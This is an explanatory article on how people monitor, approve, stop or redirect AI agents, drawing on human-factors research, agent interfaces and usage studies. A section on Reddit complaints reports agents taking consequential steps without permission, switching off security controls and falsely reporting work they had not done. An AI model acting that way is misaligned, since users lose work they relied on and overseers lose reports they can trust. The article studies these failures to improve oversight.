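# How AI agents can show their actions early enough for people to stop or redirect them

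## What has to happen for a person to stop an AI agent in time?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal a person has given it by taking several steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. It edits the file, fills in the form or sends the message itself, often faster than anyone can read along, whereas a chatbot gives the person an answer to act on. Human oversight of agents means watching, approving, stopping or reversing those steps. It draws on human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field encountered much the same difficulty decades ago with cockpits, chemical plants and undersea robots.

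Suppose someone asks an AI agent to "clear out the clutter" in their inbox, then turns to other work. The agent reads several thousand messages, archives old receipts, unsubscribes from mailing lists, deletes what it classes as junk and declines an invitation that clashes with a meeting. Some of these actions can be reversed for much longer than others. The owner can still find an archived receipt by searching for it. A deleted message usually stays in the trash folder for some weeks, unless the agent empties the folder. The reply declining the invitation reaches its recipient within seconds. Now suppose the agent has mistaken letters from a child's school for newsletters, because the school uses a bulk-mail service, and is about to delete them permanently.

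### Five stages and a deadline

To save the letters, the owner first has to notice that the agent is deleting something, which may take a while if she is in another window. She has to understand that "removing 38 list messages" includes the school. She has to decide that this is worth stopping. She has to find the stop control and operate it. Then the control has to take effect, because software that has already sent a command to the mail server may not be able to call it back. The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign of an action and the moment its effect can no longer be prevented. If *W* stands for that window, she succeeds only when

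*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(operate) + *t*(take effect) < *W*

This inequality is a way to organise the problem, not a psychological law. People sometimes notice and understand in one glance, or hit stop first and work out why afterwards. The division is useful because one slow stage is enough to miss the deadline, and because the stages call for different remedies. The *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, an air traffic control concept for handing work back from automation to a controller, has a similar sequence of four steps: identifying the need; working out whether, when and how to present information; the human perceiving and responding; and the automation implementing a solution. In the first step, somebody or something has to recognise that a person is needed. The inbox agent raises no alarm because nothing in its sorting marks the school letters as an exception,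 so the owner has to notice the problem.

In an invented example, the agent displays its deletion message ten seconds before it empties the trash. The owner takes four seconds to look up, three to read the message, two to hesitate and two to reach the button, and the software takes one more to halt. That adds up to twelve seconds, so the letters are already gone. A clearer message could help her stop the agent in time. If it named the school, for example, she might need only one second to read and one to hesitate, which would reduce the total to nine. The agent could also give her more time by announcing the deletion earlier, holding it in a queue for a minute, or pausing until she answers.

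This last kind of pause is a checkpoint, and it removes the deadline. But a person can allow an action at a checkpoint without reading or understanding it, so meeting the time condition is necessary but not sufficient for a considered intervention.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out rough limits for when a person, rather than a machine, can handle a failing process. She considered manual shutdown workable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. She also held that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a rate the person can follow, even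 if that is technically inefficient. In the inbox example, her reasoning would rule out relying on a two-second warning before permanent deletion. The product should block the deletion or wait for the person to answer.

### Four ways to supervise, and where they sit on an old scale

A product can use an approval prompt to ask the owner to allow or refuse each action. It can show her a plan preview, a list of intended steps that she can edit or refuse before the agent begins. It can let her watch the agent, which goes ahead unless she objects. Or it can leave her to review the work afterwards from a trace, the record of steps, explanations and screenshots. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that practitioners often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the finished result. After studying 695 documented incidents, they argue that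 what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent completes between points of user involvement, and not on the model alone. The same agent can therefore be easy or nearly impossible to stop, depending on how it is set up.

The usual vocabulary for such arrangements comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. Most later authors reproduce the condensed list used in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). In that list, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a narrower selection at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it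 gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if they ask, at level 9 it informs them only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores them.

| Arrangement | In the inbox | Nearest level | What limits the owner's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The agent asks before every deletion | 5 | Nothing, since the agent waits |
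| Approving a plan | She edits a list of steps, then the agent runs | 5 for the plan, about 7 for the steps inside it | Nothing before the start; afterwards, the speed of each step |
| Watching with the power to veto | "Deleting in 30 seconds" beside a cancel button | 6 | The length of the countdown |
| Reviewing afterwards | A report or log of what the agent did | 7 if the report arrives unasked, 8 if she has to open it | How long each effect stays reversible |

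The scale fits agents only loosely. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, pointed out that the title of the 1978 table confined it to "a single elemental decisive step". An agent takes hundreds of steps, and a sensible product might archive messages at level 7 and send them at level 5. Parasuraman and his co-authors had already applied the levels separately to acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The inbox agent reads and sorts with nobody involved, so an owner who approves each of 38 deletions has had no say over which of her several thousand messages came up for approval. Johnson and colleagues doubted for this reason that the levels form a true ranking, since whoever filters the options may hold more power than whoever picks among them.

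Johnson and colleagues also found a change in the veto level. In the 1978 version, the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list gives the human "a restricted time to veto". The condensed wording sets a deadline but doesn't guarantee enough time to act, as the 1978 wording does. They also noticed that the original table implied a person who monitors while the computer works, yet listed no stop function for that person. Agent products can have the same gap. A live view that shows each click as it happens, next to a stop button, looks like level 6, but the person has almost no time to stop the click on display, so the button protects only against later steps.

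Silence also has opposite effects under approvals and vetoes. If the owner is away, an agent that needs approval leaves the letters where they are, while an agent on a veto countdown deletes them when time runs out. The harshest criticism of the veto level comes from weapons control, where the stakes are far higher. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control rejects it outright in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. The committee objects that a short time to veto leaves no room for deliberation and reinforces automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's solution without looking for contrary information. That objection matters much more for sending an email that cannot be recalled than for archiving receipts, and a longer countdown answers it only if the owner is there to see it.

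### What the person has to hold in mind

Two concepts from human-factors research describe what happens during the human stages. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare all fifteen pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. These choices determine how much each scale counts toward the overall score. Many studies skip the comparisons and take a plain average. The score is easy to collect but can be hard to interpret when people are supervising agents, because they may report a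 low load either when the display is clear or when they have stopped checking.

The other concept is situation awareness, which Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divided into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The owner perceives that 38 messages are selected, understands that some are from the school, and anticipates that the agent will empty the trash once it has finished. The first two levels correspond roughly to the noticing and understanding stages. The third can give the owner time that a display of the current action cannot, because if she foresees that the agent will empty the trash, she can stop it before any sign of that step appears on the screen. In practice, each line added to the display can improve the owner's awareness but also adds to her load, because she has to read it.

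A person who approves each of an agent's actions may still lose awareness of what it is doing. In the 1990s, Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* classed accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop performance, along with monitoring for critical events and deciding whether to intervene. In all of these, the person processes information passively while the machine does the work. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored intermediate levels of automation as a remedy, on the idea that people who keep a real share of the task stay more aware of it. Repeatedly clicking "allow" may not give a person that share.

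### Why watching is the job people do badly

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, published the same year, described such jobs as combining very high responsibility with "very little to do".

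Monitoring is the first step to fail. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms break. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than the operator. Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

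Taking over is hard too, because a person needs time to understand the state of the system. Operators who control a plant by hand keep track of its state as they work, and Bainbridge observed that they might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over an automated plant has only minimal information to act on. Skills also fade without use, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

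How much of this applies to an inbox is debatable. Bainbridge wrote about trained staff on shifts, and Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on supervision dealt with trained operators of fixed-function automation, whereas agents serve ordinary users who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. The owner knows her own mail better than the agent does, which gives her an advantage over the plant operator. But she has had no training, does not keep watch, and delegated the job so that she could stop thinking about it.

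Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think the old argument fully applies. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connects existing studies and does not report a new experiment. They argue that the user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while overseeing the system, judging each request as an expert would and keeping track of the plan, the agent's current state and its earlier actions. This material arrives faster than she can review it. Repeated approval prompts also cause approval fatigue, meaning that she pays less attention to them as their number grows, and long reliance on automation erodes the skill and critical habits that a good overseer needs. The human stages in the time condition therefore have no fixed length, since a user who has lost track takes longer to understand what is happening or skips that stage.

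Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the system on them, approvals from tired people teach it to produce confident, skimmable plans, which people then examine even less. They present this as a risk and do not show it happening in a deployed product. Their argument that attention fades under a stream of prompts is better supported than their argument that supervising agents erodes a person's abilities over months or years. The complaints about attention come largely from developers' accounts of their own work, while the brain measurements they cite come from people writing essays with a language model, not from people supervising agents.

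Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the argument that better tools will fix this. They favour grouping related actions into one reviewable batch, reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement, and requiring explicit verification before consequential steps. But they insist that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session, so employers also need to provide breaks, rotation and practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge warned against a similar practice, artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would then stop trusting the system. Her objection might not apply to planted errors that the software withdraws before they can do harm, but an owner who knows that some of the alarming lines on her screen are drills must still work out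 which are real before she stops the agent.

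## What do agent products show today, and how do people supervise them?

Agent products in 2025 used much the same displays and controls. For *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) took screenshots of 22 agent systems, including ChatGPT agent, Claude Code and Google's coding agent Jules, and sorted the recurring elements into six patterns. They read papers, watched demos and tried the systems where they could, so their survey shows what the interfaces contain but not how well people use them.

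One pattern shows the agent's thoughts, plans and actions as a sequence of steps. The steps may appear in the chat, next to the agent's cursor or beside whatever the agent is editing, and some systems let the person change the plan before any step runs. In the inbox example, such a display could show the owner that the agent is sorting mail by sender and will empty the trash at the end. Feng and colleagues see two weaknesses in this pattern. The displayed reasons may not be the ones that produced the action, and the amount of detail is hard to get right, since too much overwhelms the reader and too little leaves out the school letters.

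In a second pattern, people can interrupt the agent, which pauses or stops it, or take over the browser or one step of the work. Users of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, could take control by hovering over the agent's browser, and users of ChatGPT agent could do so from a menu. Cocoa, a research tool for scientists, has a toggle that assigns each step to the person or the agent. These controls don't settle what happens to a command already under way. Feng and colleagues leave open whether an agent should abort at once, finish the current step or roll back what it has just done. That choice determines how long a stop takes to take effect, which is the last term in the time condition.

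Operator and ChatGPT agent also had a "watch mode" for sensitive places such as banking sites and email clients. In this mode the agent needs the user's direct supervision and stops taking its regular screenshots. This addresses the problem of users who are away, but it doesn't ensure that those who are present pay attention. Feng and colleagues compare an inattentive user to a Tesla driver who keeps her hands on the wheel while her mind wanders. The remaining patterns are user-written rules for when the agent must ask, a memory that users can inspect and edit, and a visible sandbox, which is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because it makes the product easier to use, but few tell users whether the sandbox is still intact. Feng and colleagues want regulators to start with features like sandbox status, which companies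 have little commercial reason to build.

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) used different methods to develop a partly similar list. They reviewed eleven agents, interviewed eight designers, engineers and researchers, and then had 20 people book rentals and shop online with a mock agent that a researcher secretly operated. Their four main categories are what users ask for, how the agent explains its activity, how users control it, and what users expect it to be able to do. The last category is easy to overlook when listing buttons and panels, but users who misjudge what an agent can do will also misjudge which of its actions need watching.

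### One interface from plan to approval

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, combines most of these patterns. It browses the web, writes and runs code, and works with files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who wants a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work.

She types the request. If it is unclear, the system's lead agent, the Orchestrator, asks her a question. It then writes a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the specialist agent that will carry it out. She can edit the steps directly, type a comment or ask for a new plan. In this case she corrects the booking link and the pick-up point. Nothing runs until she accepts the plan. The designers chose to have plans written in ordinary sentences because people can read them, although plans written as programs would have allowed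 more complicated sequences. The plans are short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks the team used to test the system. A two-step plan can leave many clicks unspecified, so when she accepts it she approves the general approach but few of the individual actions.

During the run, text updates appear on one side of the screen and the agent's browser on the other. An animation previews each browser action, so the employee can see which button the agent is about to click. The interface collapses the details of each finished step and shows progress through the plan as a bar. The team mentions that in its benchmark runs, which involved no person, logged events typically came about five seconds apart. This spacing doesn't guarantee five seconds of warning before a click, but it suggests that even someone watching closely has only seconds to object.

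She can pause the run at any point, or take control immediately by using the agent's browser. In the example, she picks a different seat. The interface displays a notice that she is in control, with a request to tell the agent what she changed. She restarts the run by sending a message, so the run stays paused while she makes corrections. If the Orchestrator later decides that the plan will not work, it needs her approval for a new one.

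Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes a component called the action guard, which decides when the agent needs a person's approval. The developers labeled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with one that never is, such as scrolling. If an action is possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button, a second language model judges whether the person has to approve it. The person can only accept or deny. Users can also require approval for every action and list the websites the agent may visit without asking. The design is weakest in the middle category, because a click can open a menu or pay for a ticket, and approval then depends on the second model telling them apart. As a further protection, the agent's browser runs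 in a sandbox and starts without any of the user's passwords or logged-in accounts. This would help the inbox owner less, since an agent has to be in her account to sort her mail.

The team told the Orchestrator to ask the user for help only after the other agents had failed. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at this instruction by informal trial, and say the main obstacle to improving it is a lack of data on the right moment to interrupt. They tested the value of such help with a language model playing the user, which, unlike a person, never looks away from the screen. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of 162 benchmark tasks alone. With a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each task, it completed 51.9% and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of that gain may have little to do with supervision, because the simulated user also supplied the answer in the 18% of tasks where the system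 produced none.

### How commercial products differ

The large companies' products vary in what they show while the agent works. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, since merged into ChatGPT agent, as a sparse chat window. The conversation included a small preview of the agent's computer, which the user could enlarge. Manus, a rival general-purpose agent, kept a live view of the computer beside the chat, with progress indicators and a detailed log of actions. Anthropic's Claude Code works in a terminal, so its user follows lines of text instead of a picture of a browser.

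After receiving a request, Manus typically outlined the steps it would take. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which it behaves most like a simple chatbot, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). The index also reports that, as of February 2026, Claude Code could read files by default but needed the user's approval to edit them or run commands. It could write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Users could also turn on automatic approval, and by August 2026 there was an auto mode in which a classifier, a model that judges each action, approves actions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's Operator handed control to the user for steps such as logging in, while OpenAI's watch mode based supervision on the kind of website the agent was visiting. Such a rule covers even harmless actions on a banking page but misses irreversible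 actions on sites not classed as sensitive.

In 2025, OpenAI's main way to let users redirect an agent was to have them take control, and users of Operator or Manus could hand control back afterwards. Users of Claude Code can interrupt it mid-task to give feedback. Correcting an agent without stopping it at all is a newer possibility. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, listed "real-time steering" among the oversight features the company was developing for Claude Code. With this kind of steering, someone who only wants the agent to leave the school's letters alone could tell it so without restarting the whole cleanup, but the message would still have to reach the agent before it deleted them.

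Google's products are harder to assess on these points. Feng and colleagues surveyed Jules and Gemini Deep Research, and Liang and colleagues reviewed Project Mariner, Google's browser agent, but the commercial examples of takeover and watch mode in Feng's survey come from OpenAI.

### What developers say they are aiming for

*Practices for governing agentic AI systems* (2023), an OpenAI paper by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, predates the products described above. It proposed that people should be able to read an agent's activity, interrupt the agent, and approve some actions beforehand, and that agents should have sensible default behaviour. Feng and colleagues trace several of their patterns back to these proposals.

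Microsoft Research holds that people should not have to watch an agent constantly, and that the agent should ideally contact them when it needs help and supply the context they need to give it. Anthropic goes further and opposes any rule that a person must approve every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks the test should be whether people can monitor and intervene. It trains its Claude models to ask when a request is ambiguous, and urges product developers to give users a trustworthy view of what an agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it.

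Anthropic sells agents, so it has an obvious interest in rules that do not slow them down. But Mitchell and her co-authors, who are far more worried about human oversight, also want fewer and better approvals. They and Anthropic disagree about what should replace the approvals that are removed. Anthropic expects experienced users to monitor the agent and step in when needed, which is close to the job that Bainbridge thought people do worst. The best available evidence on whether users manage this comes from Anthropic's own records.

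### More automatic approval, and more interruption

Anthropic used data from late 2025 to early 2026 from two sources: Claude Code and its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but in the API it sees only individual tool calls, which are requests by the model to take an action such as running a command or sending a message. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude classify them.

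In this study, a turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, which is longer than most people are likely to watch a terminal.

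Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full automatic approval, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but the rise was four percentage points, and The Decoder, a technology news site, called it slight. Experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

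Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action at an approval prompt, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. If that is right, their supervision could be better targeted, because they no longer check dozens of harmless edits and have more attention left for the one that matters. But with automatic approval, the agent no longer waits for a decision before it deletes something, so the user has to catch the deletion within the intervention window.

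The same figures could appear even if nobody had become better at supervising. Suppose a beginner and an experienced user each object to nine of the agent's actions in a hundred turns. The beginner refuses four at approval prompts and interrupts for the other five. The experienced user sees no prompts and interrupts for all nine. The interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, but the amount of supervision is the same. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approvals. People who disliked working with the agent presumably left before their 750th session, so the two groups may differ in more than experience.

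There is a deeper limit to what such records can show. The number that matters for safety is a catch rate:

catch rate = harmful actions stopped before they took effect ÷ harmful actions the agent attempted

Anthropic measured the share of turns that people interrupted. People may interrupt after the damage is done, or for reasons unrelated to damage. When Claude sorted the reasons for interruptions, the largest group, at 32%, was people supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. When nobody interrupts, the agent may have done nothing wrong, or the user may have missed the problem. To calculate the share of harmful actions that people catch, researchers would need to know which actions were harmful whether or not anyone reacted, and a log of clicks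 and messages doesn't contain that information.

Claude judged that only 0.8% of the 998,481 API tool calls in the sample were irreversible, which supports the view that approving every action wastes attention. That is still about 8,000 actions that nobody could undo, although some may have been tests or simulations. Claude also found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these last two figures as upper bounds because, in its checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

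### How often the agent stops itself

When an agent stops to ask about something, people don't have to notice it themselves. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

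In *SWE-chat*, an independent dataset, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work on public projects. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Anthropic found the reverse, with the agent asking more often than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues were surprised by the difference and do not explain it. The two teams may have counted different things as a stop, and volunteers who publish their logs are probably not typical users. Until someone reconciles the figures, a product team should not assume that the agent will ask before the user needs to interrupt.

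Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The rate was about the same when the agent wrote almost all the code, so these users had not become passive. But they did most of their correcting after the agent had finished its turn. That works well enough for code, which a developer can test and discard before releasing it, but it would not have helped with the school letters.

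### Where people run into difficulty

User studies show some of what the logs leave out. Mozannar and colleagues gave 12 people an hour with Magentic-UI and three tasks to run at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Participants rated the system as easy to use, but only 41.7% wanted to use it often. Most of their complaints were about waiting, but several were relevant to stopping or redirecting the agent. Some participants found the agent's reasoning too wordy. Most understood the red dot that marked tasks needing input, but two found it confusing. One person who had looked away found it hard to work out what the agent had done. Several changed the plan during the run and found that the agent did not take the change into account.

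Six of the 12 people saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but people did want to be asked before payments, emails and subscriptions. Four wanted a third option, besides accept and deny, for telling the agent what to do instead. Many preferred to let the agent run in the background, and one said that watching it all the time "defeats the whole purpose".

Participants did not always act on the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust the result anyway. In terms of the time condition, this participant noticed and understood the problem in time but chose not to intervene. That may have been sensible with so little at stake, and we cannot tell from the study whether the same person would have let a wrong payment through.

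Shome and colleagues watched 31 people who were new to agents use Operator or Manus to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, but the study identified five barriers. The agents had different abilities from those users expected, presumed trust they had not earned, did not adapt to different ways of working together, overwhelmed users with communication, and lacked the self-awareness needed for good collaboration. More explanation from the agents might correct users' expectations, but it would also give users more to read.

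In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found that users expect more serious agent failures to be harder to notice. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and sorted 6,623 such complaints into 23 kinds. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate written scenarios of these failures. Users can see flattery and overconfidence in an agent's replies, for example, but may not notice when it switches off a security control. Only 14 to 17 people judged each kind, and they rated imagined situations, so the results show what users expect to miss. The problem could be worse than the study suggests, because users can't report failures they never discovered.

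The Reddit complaints also suggest that agents fail to ask more often than they ask unnecessarily. There were 276 complaints about agents that took consequential steps without permission and 81 about agents that asked when they should have carried on. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an annoying prompt, so the true ratio may be less lopsided. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress, which fits with Anthropic's finding that people commonly interrupt agents for being slow or doing too much.

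About one complaint in ten, 679 in all, concerned an agent that reported doing something it had not done. One user learned only later that the agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it. Someone who reads every line of the trace can still miss a failure like this if the agent wrote those lines. A product can reduce the risk by showing, next to the agent's account, a record built from what its tools returned, such as the list of files that changed or the mail server's count of deleted messages.

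## How much warning does a person need?

An accurate display helps only if the person has time to act on it. Researchers have measured response times most thoroughly in partly automated cars, where a driver may be reading when the car reaches a situation it can't handle and signals her to take control. The usual measure, takeover time, runs from the signal, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the driver's first deliberate use of the brake, the steering wheel or a button. It records when she starts to act, which may be before she understands the situation.

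### Five seconds or seven

For *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving driving simulator. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. The researchers told participants the system was flawless and needed no watching, and gave them a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the console. After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a crash in their lane. Half the participants had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had seven. Another group drove the same route by hand, with no warning tone.

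Drivers given five seconds of warning braked after 2.06 seconds on average, or steered after 2.27. Those given seven seconds braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65. The second group therefore used about half of their two extra seconds before braking, which left the other half for getting around the crash.

Drivers' first response was a poor measure of how well they had understood the road. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes did so without first looking over their shoulder, though the next lane happened to be empty. Three drivers with the shorter warning made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Gold and colleagues interpret the frequent braking as a way to gain time to decide, which would mean that many drivers acted before they had decided what to do.

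The best evidence that understanding lags behind comes from the people who drove by hand. The researchers judged how controlled each manoeuvre was by its peak acceleration, which is high when a driver brakes or swerves hard. It averaged 5.67 m/s² among the drivers of automated cars who had seven seconds, and 2.89 m/s² among manual drivers who had only five. The drivers of automated cars had more time left after reacting, but they still drove more roughly because the extra time did not make up for having been absorbed in something else.

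The study analyzed only 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones. The difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second groups was not statistically significant, so the conclusion that shorter warnings make driving worse is based on braking and how often people checked their mirrors. The difference between automated and manual driving is much clearer, though the design cannot separate the effect of automation from that of the tablet.

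### When nothing is urgent

Most handovers need not be emergencies. A car might return control because its motorway exit is coming up, for example. Eriksson and Stanton found little research on such cases, and in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) they asked drivers in a simulator to take control when there was no danger. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, drove at 70 mph with and without a distracting task. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. The distracting task made their responses slower and more variable.

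The slowest takeover therefore took more than 13 times as long as the fastest, so an average can be a poor guide to how much warning to give. The slowest driver may have been able to react sooner, since nothing called for hurry. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers want designers to look at the whole range of times. Eriksson and Stanton add that takeover times also vary within the same person. A warning matched to a user's usual speed would still be too short when she was tired or in the middle of something else.

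### What 129 studies add

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what causes the differences, the team compared pairs of conditions within the same study that were as similar as possible apart from the factor of interest.

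| Change in the situation | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone or tablet | 1.33 s slower |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request with a sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |
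| Driver can predict the request | 0.54 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, sound and predictability come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

Zhang and colleagues explain the first row by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they feel they need to. Extra time should not make drivers less able to react, but those in no hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. Average takeover times fell from 3.95 seconds in the least urgent situations to 2.25 in the most urgent. They conclude that a low average should not necessarily be the goal, since it may only mean that the situations were dangerous. A quick click on "cancel" is ambiguous for a software designer in the same way, because the person could have understood at once or felt rushed.

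Distraction also affects the response and the understanding differently. Holding a device delays the response considerably, partly because the driver has to put it down and move her hands to the wheel. Tasks that load working memory heavily had no clear effect on takeover time, but they may still be harmful, because the meta-analysis did not measure how well drivers then responded. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which mental workload or a short deadline led to fast but hazardous reactions, with severe braking or steering.

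Earlier reviews tried to turn such results into a recommended warning time. One described anything under seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and another suggested that ten seconds was adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe figure, because the slowest responses cause the crashes and their data consist of averages. They found that response times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so anything that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers by more. The published averages also leave out participants who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they were.

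### Waiting for a yes, or going ahead without one

A driver who misses a takeover request may crash, but a pilot's automation can sometimes wait for an answer. Under what aviation researchers call management by consent, the automation proposes an action and does nothing until the pilot agrees. Under management by exception, it acts unless the pilot steps in. An approval prompt is a form of management by consent, and a veto countdown is a form of management by exception that gives the person a fixed time to object.

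*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. They moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. That is understandable, but people are also badly placed to catch a mistake when they are short of time or overloaded.

The power to refuse consent helps a pilot only if she can tell that something is wrong. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene.

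The conflicts were either goal conflicts or implementation conflicts, as defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation carries it out in an unexpected or undesirable way, or does more or less than the pilot expected.

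Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A pilot checking that the expected actions happen has no particular reason to look for extra ones.

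*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of such an addition. When a pilot selects a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions entered for the approach, because the designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the restrictions still apply, but pilots often do not notice that the computer has deleted them. Similarly, the owner of the inbox might agree to "unsubscribe from 12 mailing lists" without realising that the agent will also delete every message those lists have ever sent her, including the ones from the school.

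The evidence that more suspicion helps people catch problems is poor. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson found that pilots who trusted air traffic control highly were worse at detecting conflicts, but so were pilots who had little trust in the automation. Evidently, distrust alone was not enough for them to know where to look.

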